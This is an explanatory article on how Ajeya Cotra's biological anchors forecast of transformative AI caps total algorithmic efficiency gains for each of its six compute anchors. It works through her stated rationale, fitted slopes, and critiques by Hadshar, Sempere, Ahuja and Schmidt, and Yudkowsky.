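# Caps on total algorithmic efficiency gains in the biological anchors model of AI timelines

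## The biological anchors model and the place of the cap in it

The biological anchors model is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence will transform the world economy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used comparisons with the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could do this, and then estimated when a well-funded project could pay for it. She wrote it as a working draft at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports work on risks from AI, and it became one of the most discussed AI forecasts of the early 2020s.

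In the model, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, but only up to a cap, which is the largest total reduction that Cotra let algorithmic progress achieve by 2100. She chose a cap for each of her six estimates of training compute, and the caps range from a factor of 100 to a factor of 100,000.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The quantities are enormous, so 1e28 stands for a 1 followed by 28 zeros, and an order of magnitude (OOM) stands for a factor of ten. For scale, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, according to the 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

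Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an effect on the world at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Cotra quantified this as economic growth ten times as fast as today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her proxy for TAI was a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. TAI could come sooner than the proxy suggests if a collection of specialised systems had this effect first, or later if developers could pay for the computation but lacked the data or training environments.

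The model then estimates the year in which affordable compute (the FLOP that the best-funded project could buy for one training run) first exceeds the training requirement (the FLOP needed to train TAI). In 2020 Cotra put the median date at about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance of TAI by 2036. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved the median to about 2040.

### The six anchors

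Nobody has trained TAI, so the amount of computation it requires is unknown. Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and tried to estimate how much computation went into producing one. The estimate depends on whether it covers only a person's learning since birth or all of evolution since the first neurons, and on how closely machine learning resembles either process. She arrived at six hypotheses, called anchors, each of which gives the computation needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms.

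Under the lifetime anchor, training TAI takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra's median estimate is 1e28 FLOP, well above the roughly 1e24 FLOP she attributes to the brain itself.

Three neural network anchors start from the computation a brain performs each second. They assume a model of roughly that power, built like existing networks, and extrapolate how much data it would need. The three differ in horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective time, is needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. The short horizon runs from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to about 12 days, and the long from 12 days to about 30 years.

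The genome anchor keeps the brain-like computation per second and a long horizon but gives the model only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra told Filan that researchers do not build models like that, which is one reason she gave the anchor little weight.

The evolution anchor assumes that developers must repeat the whole process of natural selection that produced the human brain. Cotra counted the computation of every ancestor with neurons over more than a billion years. She assumed that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode worm and that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time.

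| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| No path: all six are too low | none | 10% |

Epoch AI, a research institute, gives slightly different figures in its summary. It assigns the same 65% to the three network anchors together, but 15% to the short horizon, with a median of 1e32, and 20% to the long horizon, with a median of 1e37.

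Cotra described assigning the weights as the most subjective part of the exercise. She gave the lifetime anchor less weight because models so far have always taken longer than people to learn a task. She also reduced the probability of compute requirements so low that somebody would probably have paid to meet them already. When she tried equal weights, the median barely changed, but the chance of TAI within five or ten years changed considerably.

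The distribution around each median is wide. Together, the six distributions span about 22 OOM, so a cap of two or three OOM is small compared with the uncertainty in the starting compute requirement.

### The parts of a training requirement

Cotra estimated the lifetime and evolution requirements directly, as totals. For the network anchors, and for the genome anchor with its unusual parameter count, she multiplied several quantities:

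training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point. K × P^α is the number of data points needed for training, where P is the parameter count and the constants K and α describe how this number grows with P.

Her central value for F is 1e16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She explained to Filan that this factor of ten combines two adjustments. She subtracted about one OOM because TAI need not do everything a brain does, and added about two because human designs tend to be a couple of OOM worse than evolved ones (she compared cameras with eyes). To estimate P, she used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, which perform between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second when run at human speed. She chose about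 30, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

For α she took 0.8, largely from measurements on language models by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. A comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the resulting data requirement as about 22 trillion data points. Take a horizon of 30 subjective seconds, the middle of the short range on a logarithmic scale, and the product is

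1e16 × 30 × 2.2e13 ≈ 7e30 FLOP,

close to the short-horizon median of 1e31. Lengthening the horizon a thousandfold multiplies the total by a thousand, and that is roughly the distance from each network anchor to the next.

Better algorithms could change any of these factors. A more efficient architecture lowers F. A network that does more computation with each parameter lowers P and so needs less data, and Cotra expected researchers to aim for such networks. A learning method that extracts more from each data point lowers K or α. For a model of this size, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 with K unchanged would cut the data requirement nearly thirtyfold.

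Researchers can often shorten H, even though, unlike the other quantities, it looks like a property of the task. A model learning to make coffee could get a reward for each correct step instead of only when the cup is full. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of the model, gives the example of a system that has learned to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay. It can write a whole essay by repeating that step, without ever training on complete essays. If most valuable work can be broken up like this, long-horizon problems become short-horizon ones and the requirement drops by several OOM at once.

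It is uncertain how well the formula holds. The 2022 "Chinchilla" results of Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that data needs grow in proportion to P, which would make α 1 rather than 0.8. By contrast, *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, which discusses later experiments in reinforcement learning (training by reward), reports that the computation needed still follows a power law in model size with a similar exponent, though the multiplier varies a lot between environments. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to run a simulated world for the model to learn in, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions this omission.

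Cotra's forecast gives each anchor one cap and one halving time, which is the number of years algorithmic progress takes to halve the anchor's requirement. Both apply to the product of the factors, which the forecast does not track separately after its starting year. A cap of 3 OOM is therefore a claim about F, H, K, P and α combined.

### Two rising trends and one falling one

Epoch AI summarises three trends that close the gap between what it costs to train TAI and what a project can pay. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after a total improvement of 6 OOM. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. These two trends raise the amount of compute a project can afford. The third, algorithmic progress, halves the amount of compute required every two to three years or so, up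 to the cap.

For any year t, the probability that TAI is affordable comes from adding up the anchors:

probability(t) = sum over anchors of weight × Pr(requirement in year t ≤ affordable compute in year t)

Algorithmic progress shifts an anchor's whole distribution of training compute requirements downwards, so more of it falls within the amount of compute that is affordable. Once efficiency gains reach the cap, the distribution stops shifting, and only cheaper hardware or more spending can raise that anchor's probability.

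An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose TAI takes 1e30 FLOP in 2020 and the requirement halves every three years, or falls tenfold per decade, while affordable compute starts at 1e25 FLOP and grows tenfold per decade. In one column below, the requirement keeps halving indefinitely. In the other, a cap of 2 OOM stops it from falling below 1e28 FLOP.

| Year | Requirement, no cap | Requirement, cap of 2 OOM | Affordable compute |
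|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1e30 | 1e30 | 1e25 |
| 2030 | 1e29 | 1e29 | 1e26 |
| 2040 | 1e28 | 1e28 | 1e27 |
| 2050 | 1e27 | 1e28 | 1e28 |
| 2060 | 1e26 | 1e28 | 1e29 |

The cap makes no difference until 2040. After that, the uncapped requirement keeps falling and meets affordable compute around 2045, while the capped requirement stays at its floor, which affordable compute reaches in 2050. The delay is a modest five years because affordable compute keeps growing. If hardware and spending had stopped growing in 2040, with affordable compute at 1e27 FLOP, the uncapped requirement would still have fallen to that level in 2050, but the capped requirement would have stayed above it.

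Cotra modelled algorithmic progress as a logistic curve, which is close to exponential at first and then flattens towards its maximum. Gains therefore slow down as they approach the cap, instead of stopping abruptly when they reach it, as in the example.

The cap also applies to only one of the two kinds of progress she considered, the steady improvement of architectures and learning methods. The "no path" share in the first table, which falls from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100, accounts for breakthroughs that make an infeasible problem feasible. A reader who wants to allow for a radically better learning algorithm may count it twice unless they include it in either the cap or the "no path" share, but not both.

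Finally, the model uses a probability distribution for the training requirement but not for the trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a critique from 2022, objects that these trends enter as single guesses, so uncertainty about them never widens the final forecast. The objection also applies to the caps. Someone who thinks an anchor's cap could be anything from 1 to 6 OOM has to pick one number, or run the model several times and compare the results.

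## The six caps and the reason the report gives for them

In Part 4 of the report, Cotra forecast algorithmic progress. For each anchor, she gave a halving time, a cap and the median requirement remaining in 2100.

| Anchor | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Cap (OOM) | Stated median in 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 3.5 | 2 | 1e26 |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 3 | 2 | 3e29 |
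| Genome | 3e33 | 3 | 3 | 3e30 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 2 | 3 | 3e31 |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 2 | 4 | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2 | 5 | 1e36 |

Anchors with higher requirements generally get faster algorithmic progress and more of it in total. This narrows the gap between the lowest and highest medians only from 13 OOM in 2020 to 10 OOM in 2100. Algorithmic progress lowers the medium-horizon requirement to 3e31 FLOP by 2100, which is slightly more than the short-horizon requirement in 2020.

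The short-horizon figure for 2100, 3e29 FLOP, does not match its cap of 2 OOM. It is only about 1.5 OOM below the 2020 median of 1e31, and the full reduction would leave 1e29. Slow progress cannot explain the difference, because the genome anchor has the same halving time and a larger cap, and its median falls by the full 3 OOM. The cause may be loose rounding of the 2020 median or a mistake. The spreadsheet version of the model also sets the short-horizon cap at 2 OOM, so a starting median of 1e31 gives 1e29. The discrepancy is a factor of three, equivalent to a little under two years' growth in affordable compute at the model's rates.

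### Finding and changing the caps

The spreadsheet has one column per anchor. Each anchor's cap is in the row for the "maximum OOMs of improvement" by 2100, just below the row for halving times. The limits on hardware prices and spending are single values for the whole model, and only algorithmic progress has a separate limit for each anchor.

The caps in the report limit gains relative to the 2020 level, but the spreadsheet's forecast runs from 2025 to 2100. Epoch AI explains that Cotra expected training runs to grow rapidly between 2020 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so she started the long-run trends in 2025. A separate row in the spreadsheet holds any change in each anchor's requirement up to 2025.

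That row contains zeros in the copy used for *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), so the 2025 requirements equal the 2020 ones. Someone who believes that algorithms improved tenfold in those five years can enter −1 instead. But the cap row covers improvement "by the end of the period", and the period begins in 2025. On a literal reading, an entry of −1 with a cap of 2 allows a total reduction of 3 OOM since 2020. To keep the total at 2 OOM, the user would have to lower the cap to 1.

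On Cotra's logistic curve, the halving time describes only the early years, and each later halving takes longer. Suppose the curve applies to the efficiency factor E, which is the starting requirement divided by the requirement t years later. Then

E(t) = M / (1 + (M − 1) × 2^(−t/h)),

where h is the halving time and M is the cap written as a factor, so that a cap of 2 OOM gives M = 100. With the short-horizon values (M = 100 and h = 3), the efficiency factor develops as follows:

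| Years from start | No cap | Hard stop at 100 | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 102 | 100 | 51 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 100 | 91 |

The logistic curve and a hard stop never differ by more than a factor of two, or 0.3 OOM, and they differ most around the year a hard stop would take effect. A hard stop is therefore a good enough approximation for a calculation by hand. It would be less accurate if the logistic curve applied to the number of OOM gained, because progress would then slow well before the cap.

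### Why the caps differ between anchors

Cotra varies the halving time and the cap across the six anchors. Her reason, which Hadshar quotes from page 7 of Part 4, is that if the computation needed to train TAI is already very low, as under the lifetime anchor, further algorithmic progress should be difficult and "there is not as much room to reduce compute requirements even further".

The reasoning is that each anchor implies something about how good 2020 algorithms already are. If the lifetime anchor is right, a developer in 2020 could have trained TAI with about 1e28 FLOP. Existing algorithms would then be fairly close to human learning in efficiency, and researchers would have found most of the easy improvements. If the evolution anchor is right, developers have to repeat natural selection from the first neurons to the human brain. A process that uses that much compute probably contains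 a lot of waste for researchers to remove.

Her sentence contains two separate claims, one about how hard progress is and one about how much room there is for it. The difficulty affects how long each halving takes, and the room for progress affects the cap. Slow progress can still produce a large total gain if it continues for long enough, and fast progress can end early. Someone could therefore accept the longer halving time for the lifetime anchor and still reject its cap of 2 OOM.

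At most, the argument about room gives an ordering: an anchor with a higher requirement should have a cap at least as large as an anchor with a lower one. Cotra's six caps respect this, with ties between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and between the genome and medium-horizon anchors. Very different caps respect it too:

| Anchor | Cotra's cap → median in 2100 | Smaller caps → median in 2100 | Larger caps → median in 2100 |
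|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 → 1e26 | 1 → 1e27 | 4 → 1e24 |
| Short-horizon network | 2 → 1e29 | 1 → 1e30 | 6 → 1e25 |
| Genome | 3 → 3e30 | 1 → 3e32 | 8 → 3e25 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 → 3e31 | 2 → 3e32 | 8 → 3e26 |
| Long-horizon network | 4 → 1e34 | 2 → 1e36 | 10 → 1e28 |
| Evolution | 5 → 1e36 | 2 → 1e39 | 12 → 1e29 |

The smaller and larger caps are invented, but Cotra's reason applies to them as well as it does to her own. The median for the evolution anchor in 2100 differs by 10 orders of magnitude between the smaller and larger caps.

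A simple rule happens to reproduce Cotra's numbers. It starts with 2 OOM for the lifetime anchor, adds 3 OOM evenly over the 13 OOM between that anchor and the evolution anchor, and rounds down to a whole number, which gives 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. She did not state such a rule, and six small whole numbers in ascending order are easy to fit, so the match is weak evidence that she had one in mind. Even if she did, the rule would not explain why she chose 2 OOM for the lifetime anchor and 5 for the evolution anchor.

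The argument also gives no reason to have a cap at all. It compares the room for improvement under different anchors and assumes that each will run out before 2100. At Cotra's halving times, uninterrupted progress from 2025 to 2100 would reduce the lifetime requirement by about 6.5 OOM, the short-horizon and genome requirements by 7.5, and the other three by about 11. Her caps remove more than half of that reduction for every anchor.

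The risk of extrapolating 75 years of progress from a short record is a fair reason to set some cap, but it applies equally to all six anchors and does not favour any particular number. Justifying 2 OOM or 5 OOM would require a more specific argument, such as one based on an estimate of the minimum computation the task requires, or on evidence that progress in similar fields has stalled after a certain total gain.

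### Breakthroughs and the "no path" probability

The caps limit only incremental progress. Breakthroughs, which make an infeasible problem feasible, enter the model through the fall in the "no path" probability from 10% to 3%. The anchors' weights in the spreadsheet are conditional on at least one path working, which suggests that the seven percentage points go to the anchors in proportion to their weights. Each anchor's probability then grows by a factor of 0.97/0.90, or about 8%. The medium-horizon anchor, for instance, goes from 30% to about 32%.

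The caps therefore don't apply to one effect of breakthroughs. When a breakthrough moves probability from "no path" to an anchor, one of the six finite requirements replaces a requirement of unknown and possibly enormous size, and the model doesn't limit how large that reduction can be. Such a breakthrough makes it more likely that one of the anchors is right, but it cannot take an anchor below its floor.

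Breakthroughs also have a modest effect on the forecast, adding about six percentage points by 2100. In Epoch AI's summary, the chance that TAI is affordable by then is about 78%. The anchors together hold 97% of the probability by that date, so the chance is about 80% if one of them is right. If "no path" had stayed at 10%, the total would have been about 72%.

Large improvements to methods that already work do not fit well into either category. Suppose researchers found a general way to break long tasks into short ones, so that training under the long-horizon anchor took only as much compute as training under the short-horizon anchor. The requirement would fall from 1e38 to 1e31 FLOP, a reduction of 7 OOM, which exceeds the long-horizon cap of 4 OOM. But the discovery would not be a move away from "no path" either, because the long-horizon anchor already describes a path that works.

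A user who expects discoveries like this can raise the long-horizon cap to 7, or move some weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one. Raising the cap brings the improvement in gradually, at one halving every two years, so 7 OOM would take more than 46 years. Shifting the weight takes effect at once, as if the discovery had already happened. Neither method accurately represents a sudden discovery in, say, 2045, so the best option for a user who expects one is to run the model both ways and treat the results as a range.

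### How much confidence Cotra had in the numbers

In a passage reproduced in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of the model. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), her announcement of the report, she also wrote that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not yet fully incorporated the feedback she had received since July.

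The halving times at least start from data. Cotra took halving times measured mainly for image classifiers and lengthened them for three reasons. First, the measurements came from narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Second, researchers can't directly work on reducing the compute needed to train TAI, because nobody has trained it yet, so progress has to carry over from other tasks. Third, TAI may require progress on several partly independent problems at once, such as vision, language and motor control.

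She did not say how much she lengthened them, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in whether and how far to do so. She expected many readers to change her assumptions. Working backwards from her figures, Hadshar guessed a factor of about 1.7, from a halving time of 14 months to 24 months.

The caps have even less support. The studies Cotra used measured how fast requirements had fallen, but not how far they would eventually fall. Her remarks about room for judgment also concern the halving times, so someone who follows her invitation to adjust the rate could easily leave the caps unchanged.

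Hadshar's analysis used predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters, took part in 2022. One question concerned future gains in training efficiency for image classifiers. Hadshar derived a halving time of 1.6 years from the superforecasters' answers and entered it for all six anchors. The tournament had no question about a maximum, and the spreadsheet kept caps of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 OOM. The analysis therefore kept Cotra's differences between anchors in the caps but not in the halving times.

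Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, built another variant. His best guess for the halving time was 1.3 to 1.6 years, and he also changed the anchor weights, the hardware trend and the assumed computing power of the model relative to the brain. The median date at which the computation becomes available moved from about 2052 to about 2036. His table of changed parameters does not include the caps.

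Cotra also appears to have kept the caps when she revised her forecast in 2022, though the evidence is indirect. She reviewed Hadshar's post, whose calculations from 2023 still use the original six caps. None of the main reasons Cotra gave for moving her median to 2040 was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. Hadshar reports that Cotra allowed for better chips, the discounts that large companies get, and training runs that use about half of a chip's theoretical capacity instead of a third. On spending, Cotra became slightly more doubtful that a billion-dollar training run would happen by 2025.

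Shortening the halving time without changing the caps makes the requirement reach its minimum sooner but does not lower that minimum. With the short-horizon cap at 2 OOM, a hard stop at 1e29 FLOP would take effect after about 20 years at Cotra's halving time of three years, and after about 11 years at a halving time of 1.6 years.

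## Testing the argument that a higher starting requirement leaves more room

Cotra gave her reason for varying the caps in one sentence and left most of its premises unstated. Written out in full, the argument might be:

1. Each anchor gives the computation that training TAI would take with 2020 algorithms.
2. Part of that computation is necessary, meaning that no algorithm discovered by 2100 could do without it. The rest is waste.
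3. The higher the requirement, the more waste it contains, measured in OOM.
4. By 2100, incremental progress removes the waste and nothing else.
5. An anchor with a higher requirement should therefore have a higher cap.

Premise 1 is Cotra's definition of an anchor, and premise 3 is a rough paraphrase of her sentence. Premises 2 and 4 are reconstructions, because she did not define a necessary minimum.

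Premise 3 is the one most open to doubt. If the necessary part is the floor and the waste is the room, then

log10(requirement) = log10(floor) + room.

When one anchor's requirement is 10 OOM higher than another's, the difference could come from a higher floor (the task is harder), more room (2020 algorithms are worse at it), or both. Cotra's sentence gives no way to tell how much comes from each.

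### If all six anchors shared a floor

Suppose the whole difference between anchors is waste. The floor is then the same whichever anchor is right, and the caps rise one for one with the requirements. Using the lifetime anchor's floor of 1e26 FLOP for all six gives these figures:

| Anchor | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Room above 1e26 (OOM) | Cotra's cap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 2 | 2 |
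| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 5 | 2 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 8.5 | 3 |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 12 | 4 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 15 | 5 |

Changing the floor from 1e26 would shift the caps but not the differences between them. A floor of 1e24, roughly what a brain computes in a lifetime, would add 2 OOM to every figure in the third column. Wherever the shared floor lies, the evolution anchor has 13 OOM more room than the lifetime anchor, whereas Cotra's caps for the two differ by 3 OOM.

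A shortage of time explains little of this. If progress continued without interruption at Cotra's halving times, it would use up the room of the first four anchors by 2100. By then it would also lower the requirements of the other two by 11 OOM, more than twice their caps.

One can consistently believe that there is a single true minimum amount of computation for TAI and still give each anchor a different floor. The minimum is a fact about the task, which is the same under every anchor, and this is a good argument for a shared floor. But nobody knows the minimum, and the requirement with 2020 algorithms is evidence about it. Someone who learned that the best methods of 2020 needed 1e41 FLOP would probably raise their estimate of the minimum as well as their estimate of how much computation those methods waste.

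### The much flatter line in Cotra's caps

A straight line fitted to the six caps by least squares is approximately

cap = 1.6 + 0.24 × (log10(requirement) − 28).

The fitted line gives 1.6, 2.3, 2.9, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.7 OOM, which round to Cotra's caps of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Cotra published no such formula, and the line was fitted to her numbers afterwards. It is close to the round-down rule in the previous section, which has a slope of 0.23. Because the caps are whole numbers, other lines also fit, but only if their slope is between about 0.2 and 0.3. A shared floor would give a slope of 1, which is far outside that range.

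With a slope of 0.24, each extra order of magnitude (OOM) in the starting compute requirement adds about a quarter of an OOM of room for efficiency gains and raises the floor by the other three quarters. A high starting requirement is then mostly evidence that the task is hard and only partly evidence that current algorithms are inefficient.

Someone could defend such a slope statistically. Treat the floor and the room as two independent unknowns, each normally distributed in OOM. On learning the requirement, the best estimate of the room rises with it at a slope of

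variance of room / (variance of room + variance of floor).

Under Cotra's weights, the anchor medians have a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOM. A slope of 0.24 implies standard deviations of about 3 OOM for the floor and 1.7 OOM for the room. That slope suits someone who is much less sure how hard the task is than how wasteful 2020 algorithms are. If both were equally uncertain, the slope would be 0.5, and the evolution cap would be 8.5 OOM with the lifetime cap still at 2 OOM.

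The same line could also mean that the anchors do share a floor, but that progress covers only a quarter of the distance to it by 2100. The floor would then have to be at about 2e21 FLOP, where the fitted line reaches zero. That is far less computation than it took to train GPT-3, and none of the lines that reproduce Cotra's caps gives a floor above about 1e23 FLOP, which is still no more than GPT-3 took. It is hard to believe that so little computation could train TAI, so the first interpretation is more plausible.

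A single slope also gives the same cap for a given requirement, whatever makes that requirement high. One proposed revision of the evolution anchor shows why this is a problem. The post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that a true upper bound would have to simulate evolution down to its molecules. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of criticisms, Ahuja and Schmidt calculate from the post's assumptions that this would take 1e60 FLOP. The fitted line would then give a cap of about 9 OOM and a floor of 1e51 FLOP. But almost all of the increase comes from tracking individual atoms, so a developer who found that detail unnecessary could remove nearly all of the added compute.

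The other revision comes from Ege Erdil, whose argument Ahuja and Schmidt also summarise. Humans could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, so its success on Earth does not show that success was likely. If that success depended on several improbable steps, evolution might need many attempts to produce intelligence again, and Erdil puts the correction at up to 6 OOM. The line would add about 1.4 OOM of room. But the correction mainly makes the task harder and gives little reason to think that 2020 algorithms waste more. Anyone setting a cap after revising a requirement therefore needs to know why the requirement changed.

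### Where the room could come from

The case for extra room is most concrete for the evolution anchor, because natural selection was not designed to save computation. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander doubts, for example, that human intelligence strictly required the evolution of Australia's marsupials.

Cotra named two ways to improve on a simulation of natural selection. First, the number of animals alive at any time depended on how many their surroundings could feed, and was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Second, survival and reproduction were a noisy measure of how good an animal's brain was, and developers could design environments that test the desired behaviour more directly. She offered these as reasons to think people could do better than evolution, but did not derive the 5 OOM from them.

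Her estimate of evolution's computation shows how large such savings could be:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second for each animal = 1e41 FLOP.

A population of 1e17 instead of 1e21 would save 4 OOM if selection still worked within the same number of generations. Reducing noise would save more, because the number of trials needed to tell which of two designs is better is proportional to the square of the noise. A tenfold reduction in noise therefore cuts the trials a hundredfold. These savings may overlap, since a smaller population leaves selection more exposed to chance, but a total above 5 OOM is easy to imagine. In a discussion of the anchor, one commenter guessed that optimising the simulation could save about 6 OOM.

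Only some of these savings belong in the cap. Developers in 2020 already knew how to run a simulation with a smaller population, and any savings they could have made immediately should lower the starting requirement instead. Cotra kept the median at evolution's full total and treated it as a soft upper bound. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn reduced the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. The same inefficiency can therefore justify a lower median, a lower weight or a higher cap. A user who has already lowered the median by 3 OOM because evolution was wasteful should also subtract those 3 OOM from the room left for later gains.

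Cotra did not connect the caps for the network anchors with particular factors in her formula, so the sources of room have to be inferred. The main candidate is the horizon length H, the only factor that differs between the three anchors. Its three ranges are centred, on a logarithmic scale, at about 30, 3e4 and 3e7 subjective seconds. Shortening every horizon to one second would therefore gain about 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 OOM. Cotra's caps for these anchors are 2, 3 and 4 OOM, so the total improvement she allows rises only tenfold for each thousandfold increase in horizon length.

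However, training on earlier signs of success shortens the horizon by using measures that can mislead. If a new company takes ten years to prove itself, training a model on monthly sales instead would shorten the horizon by about 2 OOM, but a company can raise its sales by selling at a loss.

Developers in 2020 could already use substitutes like this. If the long-horizon anchor is right, rather than the short-horizon or medium-horizon one, then the easy substitutes don't work well enough, and researchers would need something better to shorten the horizon. This is the best reason for a slope well below 1. It applies more to the network anchors than to evolution, where the waste is easier to identify.

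Better use of data explains less of the difference between the caps. The three network anchors have the same number of parameters and need the same number of data points, so a learning method that needs a tenth as many data points saves 1 OOM at every horizon. It would save more under the long-horizon anchor only if it also learned from what happens during each long episode instead of waiting for the outcome, which amounts to shortening the horizon.

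The genome anchor helps test this explanation. It also has a long horizon, but its cap is 3 OOM, the same as the medium-horizon cap and lower than the long-horizon cap of 4 OOM. This may be because it has few parameters, which leaves less to save elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that Cotra set the caps by total requirement, since the genome and medium-horizon totals are only 1 OOM apart and she mentions only the total when giving her reason.

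### The cost of simulating an environment

In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra counted only the computation in animals' neurons. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so developers repeating evolution would have to simulate a world as well as the brains in it. Sempere worried that the requirement might therefore be too low. A commenter also pointed out that the measured rates of algorithmic progress come from learning algorithms and may not apply to the computation needed to simulate an environment.

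Cotra had considered the computation needed to run the training environment, and assumed that running the model would take much more. This is clearly right for a model trained on text, images or video. She was less sure about rich simulated worlds, but noted that game-playing agents at the time used about as much computation as the games themselves.

For estimating a requirement, a cost of that size hardly matters, because it only doubles the total. For a cap it matters a great deal. If the environment never becomes cheaper, its share of the starting total limits the overall gain, however much the learning improves. (Computer engineers know the same principle as Amdahl's law.) Suppose the learning algorithms improve by the full 5 OOM and the environment does not improve at all:

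| Environment's share of the starting total | Total reduction (OOM) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.3 |

Estimates of the share vary enormously. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the computation needed to run two existing simulations for a billion simulated years. The hardware for the video game Minecraft would perform about 5e27 FLOP, and a model of the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4e29. Both are negligible compared with 1e41, and even with the evolution anchor's floor of 1e36, so neither would affect the cap. But 1e21 animals could not live and compete in one copy of Minecraft.

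A more generous calculation in the comments on Sempere's post allots every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface the power of a high-end graphics card, about 1e12 FLOP per second. Simulating the whole planet for one second would then take about 4e24 FLOP, compared with 1e25 for the neurons, so the environment would make up more than a quarter of the total. The commenter concluded that this would be a rounding error, which is fair for a requirement that is uncertain by several OOM. But if the computation needed for the environment never fell, the evolution anchor's cap would be about half an OOM instead of 5.

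That is the extreme case, because simulations can also be made to use less compute. The same commenter suggested using a smaller planet and simulating in detail only the places where animals are. Another commenter thought that training under the evolution anchor might look more like playing simple games for an extremely long time, so the environment could remain a tiny share of the compute.

The reply most relevant to the caps is that Cotra's spreadsheet has separate settings for each anchor, so someone who expects slow progress in simulation can lower the evolution cap or lengthen its halving time without changing the other five anchors. A commenter answered that being able to change a number does not show that the original was right. Both sides agreed that the evolution anchor has little effect on the overall forecast.

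The objection is still a serious challenge to the ordering of the caps. The anchor with the highest requirement is also the most likely to need an elaborate simulated world. If simulating that world takes a lot of compute and the simulation's efficiency improves slowly, that anchor could have the lowest cap. Nobody has good evidence on how much compute the simulation would need. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve and made little progress. They also concluded that the exercise defeats the purpose of the anchor, since it replaces what evolution did with speculation about what might have been enough.

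### Switching to a cheaper method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from AI, rejects the premise that developers would follow any of the six paths. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that AI advances through changes of method, such as the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. On this view, estimating how much computation TAI would need with 2020 algorithms is like asking how much ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would need to match GPT-3, when no amount would be enough. He concludes that forecasters should discard the biological anchors.

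His argument concerns the whole model, but it also applies to the caps. Researchers who found a method that needed less compute would not use 1e41 FLOP to repeat evolution. If that method needed no more than the lifetime anchor's 1e28 FLOP, the requirement would fall by at least 13 OOM, and the whole distance between the two anchors would count as room for efficiency gains. The slope would then be 1, as with a shared floor. Even 1e28 FLOP would not be a lower limit, because a new method could need less than any of the anchors.

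In the discussion that followed, one participant distinguished between improving an algorithm and replacing it, which helps explain both positions. Programmers often reduce compute tenfold by improving an existing algorithm or its implementation. A reduction by a factor of 1e10 nearly always comes from a different class of algorithm, and the compute the old one needed is then weak evidence of how much the new one needs. Caps of 2 to 5 OOM are reasonable for improvements to a method that developers keep using, but much harder to defend as limits on what researchers could save by replacing it.

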